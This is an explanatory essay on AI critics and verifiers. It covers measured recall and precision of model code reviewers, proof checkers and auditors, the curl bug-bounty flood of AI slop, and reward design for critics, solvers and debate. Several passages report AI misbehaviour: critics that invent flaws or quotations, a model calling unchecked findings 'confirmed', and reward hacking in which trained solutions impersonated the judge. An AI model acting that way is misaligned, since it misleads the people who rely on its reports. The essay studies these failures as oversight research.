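The usual searches would have missed the dragging even with a perfect simulator, because they end a run at the first collision. In adaptive stress testing, the adversary's goal is a collision, and nothing the car does afterwards affects the reward. The filters for unavoidable crashes would have made the dragging even harder to find, because they are meant to discard cases like this one, in which a person suddenly lands in front of a car that is driving properly.

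The specification was at fault as well. If it says only that the car must not hit anyone, the car has already violated it at the first impact, so dragging the person counts as no worse than stopping. A critic would have to check what the car should do after a collision. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor bump from the side, so the critic would also have to check what happens if the car misjudges the impact. Cruise's recall notice, which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes in a document about its own investigation, describes almost exactly that case, in which the car hits a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" and then tries to pull over. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

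The warehouse specification has the same gap. It limits the chance of hitting a worker but doesn't cover what the vehicle does afterward. A vehicle that hit someone and then drove on to its charging bay with the worker trapped underneath would break no further rule.

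## How good are language models at finding flaws?

A simulator search would not reveal that the warehouse specification has no rule for what the vehicle does after a collision. To find that gap, someone has to read the specification and think of the case, which a language model can attempt. A model's success rate at finding flaws is easiest to measure on software, because developers keep records of real bugs and can run tests.

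### The first AI critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a good critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who did not.

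The models were better at judging whether a summary contained a flaw than at stating what the flaw was, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. It may therefore be worth asking a critic for a yes-or-no verdict on whether there is a flaw, as well as a list of objections. If the verdict is yes but the list is empty, the judge would have a reason to keep looking.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to review ChatGPT's code. Paid programmers inserted bugs into the code and ranked critiques of it, and the training favoured the kinds of critique they ranked highly. On code with errors ChatGPT had made itself, programmers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. This preference rate doesn't show what share of the bugs CriticGPT found.

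CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than the human reviewers did. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. When programmers edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer false ones. The programmers mostly helped by deleting comments and seldom added any.

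CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people rechecked the answer using its critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In the rest, the reported problems were minor or not real.

### Code reviewers in daily use

OpenAI now has an AI reviewer check every code change inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that code authors made changes after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 53 per cent for comments on human-written code and 46 per cent for comments on code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Unlike CriticGPT, the reviewer can read the whole code base and run programs,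 which improved both its recall and its precision.

The 52.7 per cent figure is a rough substitute for precision, since an author can ignore a real bug or make a needless change to satisfy the reviewer. There is no equivalent figure for recall, which OpenAI measured only on bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed.

OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. It wants comments for which the following quantity is high:

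P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a safety engineer needs four hours to check an objection to the warehouse model, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing another hour. If finding a real flaw saves 40 hours of repairs, the critic should raise any objection with more than about a 12 per cent chance of being right. If the flaw could cripple a worker, and the company values preventing that at 4,000 hours, the threshold falls to about 1 in 800. A safety critic should therefore raise many objections that a code reviewer should withhold, at least while the engineer has time to check them.

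In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers caught bugs that people had found in real projects. They traced each bug to the change that introduced it and gave that change to an AI reviewer, without mentioning that it contained a bug. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, identified the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9 per cent of 1,000 open-source cases. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so in 47.7 per cent.

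Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting the change, but only 64.2 per cent of those discovered later. The test doesn't include bugs that nobody has found, and the model could miss an even larger share of those. Performance also dropped by up to 25.5 per cent on a large company's private code, where a reviewer more often needed to know about the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from these results how many bad comments a developer would have to read for each good one.

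### What repeated readings add

Dong (2026) reports both rates in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. An AI system wrote Python functions for short programming problems. Dong kept 110 functions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and a sample of 150 that passed both. An AI auditor then read each function alongside the problem statement and the visible tests, and decided whether to block it. The bugs were hard to find because the visible tests had already removed the easier ones.

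A single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 10.7 per cent of the defective functions. Dong then repeated the reading independently and counted a function as blocked if any reading blocked it. Eight readings blocked 30.0 per cent of the defective functions, with the eighth still adding almost two percentage points, but they also blocked 16.0 per cent of the correct functions.

| Auditor | Readings | What counts as a block | Defective functions blocked | Correct functions blocked |
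|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | Serious findings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | Serious findings | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Three model families together | 20 | Serious findings | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | Serious findings | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | Any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the same reviews. The model objected to most of the defective functions but graded nearly all its objections as minor, so Dong measured its recall as 59.1 per cent with minor objections counted and 3.6 per cent without them.

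When flaws are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real findings. Of the 1,020 functions that passed the visible tests, 110 (about 11 per cent) were defective. At the rates for eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra, the auditor would block 33 of the defective functions and about 146 of the 910 correct ones, so only 18 per cent of the functions it blocked would be defective.

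The auditors may not have had enough information to find some of the bugs. Three model families all missed the same 57 defective functions. For 44 of these, two AI raters concluded that the problem statement didn't specify what the function should do in the case the hidden tests checked. No person confirmed this, and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the experiments. If the raters were right, the useful objection would have been that the specification was ambiguous.

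### Proofs and scientific work

Language models that check written proofs also accept wrong proofs and reject correct ones. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 wrong proofs and rejected 95 correct ones. The most common error it missed was a step that didn't follow from the previous ones, and it rejected 94 of the 95 correct proofs because it was too strict. Prompts that push a model to find more errors can make it reject more correct proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), such prompts led models to reject up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), AI audits of formal theorem statements had high recall but low precision, and were least reliable when the formal version subtly changed the intended meaning.

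Finding flaws in published research is harder still. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that AI checkers find errors in papers that experts then confirm, but with low precision. Dong cites a 2025 benchmark of errors serious enough to need a published correction, on which no model exceeded 21.1 per cent recall or 6.1 per cent precision. At that precision, a reader would have to check about 16 objections to find one real error. The models tested are now well out of date.

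Dong's own tests on scientific results went better. Each item contained a program, a log of its output, a results file and a report. An ordinary script that compared the numbers caught all 49 items in which the files disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer itself. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000.

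The auditor also flagged 12 of 74 items that were supposed to be free of errors. Dong read all 12 objections and found that eight identified real defects, which Dong had introduced by accident. Anyone who measures a critic's false alarms needs to check them in the same way to avoid penalizing the critic for finding defects the tester missed.

The auditor flagged 65 of 140 tables of scientific data that contained a planted fault, and 4 of 140 that didn't. In one table, it noticed that three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres couldn't have an average radius of 1.6, because the largest radius had to be at least 135 and the average at least 45. The error came from a value in the wrong unit. The auditor missed every table with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, faults it could have found only by comparing many rows. A program written from the data's documentation caught 92 of the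 140 faulty tables, and the two methods together caught 112.

### Critics who accept the author's framing

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at why critics fail. An AI author answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The puzzles required the author to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The paper's counts give these rates for the critics:

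| Critic | Task | Wrong answers it rejected (recall) | Rejections that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 78% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 63% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 49% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 47% | 83% |

Elasky and colleagues reviewed cases in which a critic endorsed a wrong answer, and found that in 85 to 100 per cent of them the critic had accepted the framing of the problem used by the answer's author. On a grid puzzle, for example, the critic checks that the author applied a rule consistently but not whether it was the right rule. An AI model classified the cases, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

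False objections were rare on the puzzles and more common on code, where critics often fabricated a trace (a step-by-step account of what a program does). One critic traced a correct program for a tournament problem but left out the line that reduces a counter, so it predicted that the program would print −1 when it actually prints 3. When the author pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace, a dispute that running the program would have settled.

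Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it made the judge less careful. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. In one case the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge overruled the objection by citing a special rule for *n* = 0 that the program didn't contain.

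### When criticism makes the result worse

Bad criticism can be worse than none. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model guided the search for a good prediction program. Each search could try 8 of 96 ready-made designs, and after each try the critic read the scores so far and recommended the next design. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. In the worst case, the search ended with a score of 0.68 instead of 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In that search, the critic found a strong design in the first round and praised it in every later round, but kept recommending worse ones.

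Random mistakes did almost no damage, because the search always keeps the best design found so far. Mistakes that consistently pointed the wrong way wasted one try after another. Du and colleagues express this in a simplified model. Suppose the critic's advice is worth *m* random tries in a fraction *q* of the rounds and worth nothing in a fraction β. The critic can then help only if

*q*(*m* − 1) > β

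so that it gains more tries than it wastes. If good advice is worth three random tries and comes in one round in five, the critic can afford to waste at most two rounds in five.

A critic could not help much in this experiment, because even perfect advice would have beaten random choice by less than 0.01. Stronger critics did much less harm, and Claude Haiku 4.5 roughly matched random choice. The small model also did almost no harm when the search had 20 tries and 250 designs. But the difference between random and consistent errors probably matters in other settings too. If a critic attributes every long stop in the warehouse to the tyres, the engineers could keep testing tyres when the actual cause is a wet floor.

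### Bugs that ordinary review missed

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, has published examples of bugs that frontier models missed in ordinary review but that work on formal proofs exposed. The company is describing its own work, based on a handful of trials, in a post that also recruits engineers for proof work.

Monad holds back a reserve in each account so the owner can pay transaction fees. The code protecting the reserve checked an account's balance while other transactions were still running, but didn't record that the result depended on that balance, so the system didn't repeat the check if another transaction then changed the balance. The bug crashed one computer on a test network.

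In June 2026 the company gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty code and the design document. Claude missed the bug, and the only bug it reported in the code wasn't real. The company then supplied a formal specification of what the code should do. Claude at first produced a bogus proof when asked to sketch one, but it found the bug when asked for a counterexample.

Engineers also found an error in the company's C++ code while trying to prove the code correct. Claude missed this error even when given a hint about what kind to look for. But in one design document, Claude found a subtle bug despite overlooking a simpler one, and Opus 4.8 found another bug in ordinary review that Opus 4.6 had found only while attempting a proof.

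The company advises stating a precise property and asking for a counterexample before attempting a proof. For the warehouse, that could mean asking for a trip on which the vehicle takes longer to stop than the model allows, which is much more specific than "review this model". But such a request won't reveal that somebody chose the wrong property.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) inserted textbook bugs into code changes that were typically five lines long. They scored models by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on real changes, which were typically 117 lines long.

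Much of that gap may come from the scoring. For the real changes, a program counted whatever a bug fix had altered as a bug, although such fixes often include unrelated edits. On 50 other real changes, labelled by people, the same model had 41.2 per cent recall and 32.6 per cent precision. That gives an F1 of 0.364, still less than half its score on planted bugs.

CriticGPT's tests with inserted bugs had the opposite bias. Those bugs were unusually subtle because the programmers who inserted them checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The natural bugs in the same study were probably easier to find than average, because a person had already noticed them. Any test built from known bugs has this problem, including the one by Yang and colleagues.

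Having an AI system plant the flaws introduces a different bias. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84 per cent of AI-written student errors for real ones, but the AI-written errors were mostly clean, single mistakes, while real students' errors were messier. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that AI systems' errors in mathematics fall into recurring types, while human errors vary more. If an AI system writes the warehouse model, a critic trained on AI errors may be good at catching that system's slips but worse at catching a misunderstanding that began with the managers.

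Omitted variables are especially hard to plant realistically. If a tester deletes friction from a finished model, clues may remain, such as a braking formula with an unexplained constant. Such clues may be absent from a model whose author never considered friction.

### From code to world models

In most of these studies, researchers could use a program or a confirmed bug to check whether an objection was right. They could not use either to check an objection that workers will start to run when a new manager shortens their breaks. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic because they could check the answers, and they say the idea that critics would also help in more open-ended fields is an untested hypothesis.

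Some skills should carry over to reviewing world models and safety specifications, especially checking arithmetic, units and physical plausibility. Noticing that an average radius is impossibly small is much like noticing that a stopping distance is too short for the vehicle's speed and grip. Critics will probably be worse at finding omitted variables. The drop in performance on private code suggests that they struggle when the evidence lies outside the document. A critic that accepts the author's framing is also unlikely to look for what that framing leaves out.

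*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an economist's use of Codex to attack claims in economic theory, a task closer to criticizing a world model. Some of Codex's objections were false alarms, caused by differences in convention or demands for needless generality. The economist therefore treated each objection as a lead to investigate, but didn't measure how often those investigations reached the wrong conclusion.

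Automatic checks can raise false alarms, so someone still has to sort their results. In one set of mathematical statements, Mei and Douglas found that 8 of the 12 statements their checks had flagged contained real defects. The other four were false alarms caused by mistakes in connecting the numerical check to the project's data. An engineer who replays a critic's trip in a simulator could make the same kind of mistake by entering the load in pounds instead of kilograms.

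Even precision is hard to measure when the judge can't tell which objections are correct. The warehouse's engineers could count how many objections led to a braking test or a change in the model, much as OpenAI counts changes to code. But this method would count a correct warning as a false alarm if nobody could test it.

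## How should AI critics be rewarded?

How the engineers score objections affects which objections they get. If they count every untestable warning as a false alarm, a critic that learns from the scores will stop giving such warnings. Rewards are calculated the same way for human reviewers and AI critics, though a human's reward may be money and an AI's is usually a number that training uses to make some behaviour more likely.

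### When is an objection worth raising?

Suppose a critic gains *b* when the judge upholds an objection, loses *c* when the judge rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the critic has probability *p* of being right and the judge makes no mistakes, raising the objection earns on average

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

An objection has a positive expected reward when *p*, the critic's chance of being right, is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the reward for an accepted objection and *c* is the penalty for a rejected one. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, the critic should object whenever its chance of being right is more than 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If there is no penalty for rejected objections, the threshold is zero and the critic should report every objection it can produce.

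The warehouse's owner can choose *b* and *c* to match what objections are worth. In the earlier example of the engineer's time, a correct objection gained the owner 36 hours of work and a false one lost 5. Setting *b* = 36 and *c* = 5 gives the critic a threshold of 5/41, or about 12 per cent, which is the same as the owner's.

A careless judge changes this calculation, because the critic's reward depends on the judge's verdict, not on whether the objection is true. If the judge wrongly upholds one false objection in ten, then with *b* = 10 and *c* = 1 a false objection still earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 on average. Training would then encourage the critic to invent flaws.

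A flat reward also gives a critic as much for finding a flaw that would scratch a pallet as for finding one that would crush a foot. A reward of 100 for a serious flaw corrects this by lowering the threshold for reporting it from 9 to 1 per cent, but the critic then gains by calling every flaw serious. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, has handled well over a thousand reports of security flaws in it. He writes in *Category Archives* that it is "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem. One remedy is to increase the penalty with the claimed severity, so that a critic who calls a minor flaw serious loses 10 instead of 1.

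A bonus for novelty stops ten critics from reporting the same puddle, but a critic can collect it repeatedly by reporting a puddle in aisle 3, then another in aisle 4. A critic can also earn it by inventing situations so odd that nobody has reported them. Stenberg describes AI models that string together "crazy" combinations of curl's options, which nobody is likely to use, until something unexpected happens. There are almost infinitely many such combinations. In the warehouse, a critic could always find a new collision by adding another simultaneous equipment failure. Weighting each objection by how likely the situation is would help, but the judge would then have to estimate that likelihood too.

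### What happened to curl's bug bounty

The curl project began offering money for reports of security flaws in April 2019, with *c* close to zero. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities by July 2025, or about $1,100 each. But only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, and about 20 per cent were "AI slop", meaning plausible-looking, AI-generated reports that nobody had properly checked.

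HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowered a user's reputation after a bad one. This hardly mattered to newcomers, who could open another account. A reporter with a 5 per cent chance of a reward could expect about $55 per report, a good return on a few minutes with a chatbot. Most of the burden fell on the curl team, because each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour each, and sometimes three hours. At 20 reports per genuine flaw, reviewing them took at least 30 hours for each flaw, and some members of the team might have only three hours a week for curl.

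Stenberg considered charging reporters a fee, refundable if their report was sound. By the formula above, a $100 fee would have set the threshold at about 8 per cent. But the fee seemed too hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

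Report quality then recovered. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that from March 2026 the project confirmed 15 to 16 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and that slop had stopped being a problem. Better AI tools seem to have mattered more than the end of payments. When someone asked online what had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects also told him that they had seen the same trend. Still, the two changes came within weeks of each other, so curl's figures alone can't separate their effects.

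Ending the payments didn't stop people from reporting. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had paid for in its first six years. The higher precision didn't reduce the judges' work, because the number of reports rose so much. In May the project received more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes working through them almost all day, every day. In October the project began sending all but the most serious reports to a public list, partly so that outsiders could help judge them.

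Some of the reports came from AI developers' own scans. In May 2026, the curl team received an analysis of its code by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws. The analysis listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. The model had labelled the findings "confirmed" before anyone else had confirmed them, so a reward based on that label would have credited it with five vulnerabilities instead of one.

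A critic's reward also depends on which findings the judge accepts, as a later scan shows. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the curl team confirmed five (11 per cent). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the facts backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. With a reward of *b* = 10 for each accepted report and a penalty of *c* = 1 for each rejected one, the scan would have earned 10 points if only vulnerabilities counted, and 406 if any real bug did. The team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the same reports might have scored better a year earlier.

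A scheme that paid the same for every vulnerability would also have valued the scanner's best result no more than the least important of the 45. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the scanner had reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which in rare circumstances could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours.

Stenberg now asks reporters for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. A reproducer is a witness, and requiring one adds work mainly for people who send bad reports, since it is much easier to build for a flaw that exists.

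### When a good author leaves nothing to find

The opposite problem arises when flaws are rare. Suppose only 2 per cent of the documents from the warehouse model's author contain a flaw. The critic finds half of the flaws it looks for, earns 100 for each, and spends 2 on every search. A search then earns 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 on average, so the critic loses an average of 1 per search and does better by approving everything unread. At these rates, searching is worthwhile only if more than 4 per cent of documents are flawed.

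The owner could raise the reward above 200, but unless the charge for false objections also rises, this would lower the reporting threshold and bring in more weak objections. The owner could also plant flaws. If the owner plants a flaw in 10 per cent of documents, and these flaws are as easy to find as natural ones, a search earns about 6 and costs 2. However, five-sixths of the critic's earnings then come from planted flaws, so it will mainly learn to find those. If testers usually plant wrong numbers, the critic has little reason to look for missing variables. The owner also has to record the planted flaws and remove them before the verifier starts on the final version.

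### The solver and the auditor

In that example, the author's error rate was fixed. An author that is also learning may make more errors once nobody checks its work. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to challenge them. The idea comes from the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the penalty.

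The solver gains a little from bad behaviour, such as giving a persuasive wrong answer, and loses if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches, but pays for every audit and pays more if the answer was good. The two are in balance when

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

share of answers audited = solver's gain from bad behaviour / solver's loss if caught

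Suppose an auditor gains 100 points for catching a bad answer, loses 2 for each audit and loses a further 10 for each false alarm. In equilibrium, 98/110 of answers, or about 89 per cent, are good. If the solver gains 1 point from a bad answer and loses 10 when caught, the auditor checks 10 per cent of answers.

When the owner doubles the solver's punishment to 20, the share of audits falls to 5 per cent, but the share of good answers stays at 89 per cent. The heavier punishment makes the solver behave better at first, but the auditor then finds less and checks less often, until the solver is no worse off than before. To get better answers in the long run, the owner has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the reward for a catch to 1,000 increases the share of good answers to about 99 per cent.

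Agarwal and colleagues show that training doesn't have to settle at this balance, and they propose adjusting the rewards during training. They tested the idea with two copies of a small coding model, a solver and an auditor. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor either stayed silent or wrote one test that the program should fail if it had a bug. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well each had worked so far.

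With this controller, the share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 per cent, while with fixed rewards it stayed at about 60. Much of the improvement came from declining to answer, but the solver tended to decline problems it would have got wrong. When the experimenters forced it to answer those problems, it failed on 86 per cent of them, compared with 58 per cent of all problems. On a second set of problems, the solver trained with this controller again gave far fewer wrong programs than one trained with fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

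In one of the runs with fixed rewards, the auditor was silent 99.7 per cent of the time halfway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor too little to gain. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60 per cent of the solver's answers to new problems were still wrong. The rewards also favoured silence. A successful test earned 1 point and a false alarm lost 1, so a test was worth submitting only if the auditor was at least 50 per cent sure it would succeed. Silence had no penalty when the program was wrong and earned a small bonus when it was right.

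Adding more critics also creates a free-riding problem. Suppose 12 per cent of documents are flawed, three critics each independently find half of the flaws when they search, and all three receive 100 whenever any of them finds one. If two are already searching, they will find three-quarters of the flaws. Searching would add 0.12 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.5 to the third critic's expected reward but costs 2, so it does better by not searching. Agarwal and colleagues suggest rewarding only complaints that contribute to a correct verdict, but admit that it may be hard to tell which ones do.

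They also propose penalising the auditor for any flaw it lets through. The judge reviews every answer that the auditor challenges and a random sample of the rest. The penalty is a weak incentive to search when flaws are rare. In the example where 2 per cent of documents have flaws, if an engineer who never misses anything rechecks one approved document in 20, the penalty for a missed flaw has to exceed 2,000 before searching is worthwhile for the auditor. Planting flaws would probably take fewer resources.

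### Rewards for being right and for being useful

Developers who train a critic on problems with known answers can reward it for correctly judging whether the work is right, or for helping the author improve it. The second seems closer to what they want, since a correct verdict with no explanation doesn't help anyone repair a model.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this reward doesn't work well alone. In the experiments, one language model answered a mathematics problem, a critic commented, and the first model revised its answer. When the critic was rewarded for the correctness of the revised answer, or for the improvement over the first one, it became too cautious, learning to preserve right answers but correcting few wrong ones. A third reward gave 1 point when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. This made the critic too aggressive,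 so it fixed more wrong answers but also caused more right ones to become wrong. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, but worse at judging the other.

Their solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict agrees with the known answer. In the second, it earns a reward when the revised answer is correct. A smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for changing too much preserve what it learned in the first stage. On a standard set of competition maths problems, a model with seven billion parameters got 45.7 per cent right without a critic and 58.4 per cent with this one. With CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the revised answer, it got 53.9 per cent. The new critic's verdicts were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for CTRL. A critic of world models probably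 needs both rewards too, or it could learn either to approve the author's friction value every time or always to demand a new one.

Authors also have to learn when to ignore a critic. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, train a model to answer a science question, receive a comment and answer again. The comments may be hostile, neutral or approving, but they contain no information about the answer. The reward depends on both answers:

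| First answer | Second answer | Name | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

A reward based only on the second answer can't distinguish between the first two cases, or between the last two. If criticism corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, the final score doesn't change. The weights also make the author less willing to change its answer. On a question with two possible answers, an author rewarded only for the final answer should switch when it estimates that its first answer is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. With these weights, it should switch only when that estimate is below about 41 per cent.

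The average score after the comments rose from 38.2 to 51.5 per cent for a model with four billion parameters, and from 45.4 to 55.6 per cent for one with nine billion. But an author gets a higher reward for correcting a wrong answer than for being right from the start. Xu and colleagues apply the training mainly to the second answer, which gives the model little reason to exploit this. If a company rewarded the author of the warehouse model in the same way for all of its work, including the first draft, the author could gain by leaving an easy mistake for the critic to find.

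### Winning a debate

Both of these methods need someone who already knows the right answer, whereas debate is meant to work without such a person. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If both debaters are good enough, each raises the strongest point against the other, so the judge only has to assess the last point instead of comparing every destination. The method depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".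 Later versions break a long argument into smaller ones, which helps when no single step is easy to check.

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate in which two agents argued about a handwritten digit by showing the judge one pixel at a time. With six pixels, the judge, a simple image classifier, was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent without the debate. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent them. In a debate about whether the warehouse floor gets wet, the agents could invent evidence unless someone can check the floor.

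*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward, which leaves room for reward hacking, where a model learns to please the judge without doing the task. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the right answers only to measure the results.

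In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short reply. The judge then voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes went to the solution, its author's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
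|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between an AI judge and the true answers. The difference of two percentage points is small. It matters more that accuracy held with debate as training continued. Without a critic, the model's accuracy fell even though its reward kept rising, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about nine in ten of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Stable accuracy is valuable when nobody knows the true answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

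The critic didn't become honest, however. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded. The reporting threshold explains why: a critic that concedes earns almost nothing, and one that raises a false objection can't earn less than zero, so *c* is effectively zero. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long replies. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited it to between 50 and 150 words, and think that without some such restriction critics will usually learn to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with easier problems. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic did learn to win with spurious objections.

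When the experimenters weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solution's author reply made the judge more accurate again.

The team also trained a critic using the true answers. It quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth. In that experiment, the judge limited progress more than the critic's ability did. For the warehouse, this suggests that some of the effort should go into improving the judge, for example by giving it a simulator and the vehicle's logs.

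### Verdicts that come late or never

The experimenters could look up the answers to the mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate may work less well where no such answer exists, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. Many objections to a world model can't be checked against a known answer. For example, it could take years to find out whether the earlier warning that workers would start to run under a new manager was right.

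Waiting to learn whether a critic was right isn't practical when the critic is an AI system, since its developers will probably have replaced it by then. Waiting can also mislead the judge. Suppose the critic correctly warns of a hazard that would cause one accident every 20 years on average. There is about a 90 per cent chance of no accident in the first two years, so a judge who rejects any warning not followed by an accident within two years would probably penalise the critic for a correct one.

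Rewarding the critic according to the judge's opinion allows the reward to be assigned immediately, but the judge's errors weaken the incentives for both the critic and the solver. Agarwal and colleagues calculate the effect in their game. Suppose the judge condemns 80 per cent of bad answers and 30 per cent of good ones. When an answer is judged, being bad then raises the solver's chance of punishment by 50 percentage points, compared with 100 under a perfect judge, so the auditor has to send twice as many answers to the judge to deter bad ones. They also advise against recording an answer as correct merely because nobody has judged it.

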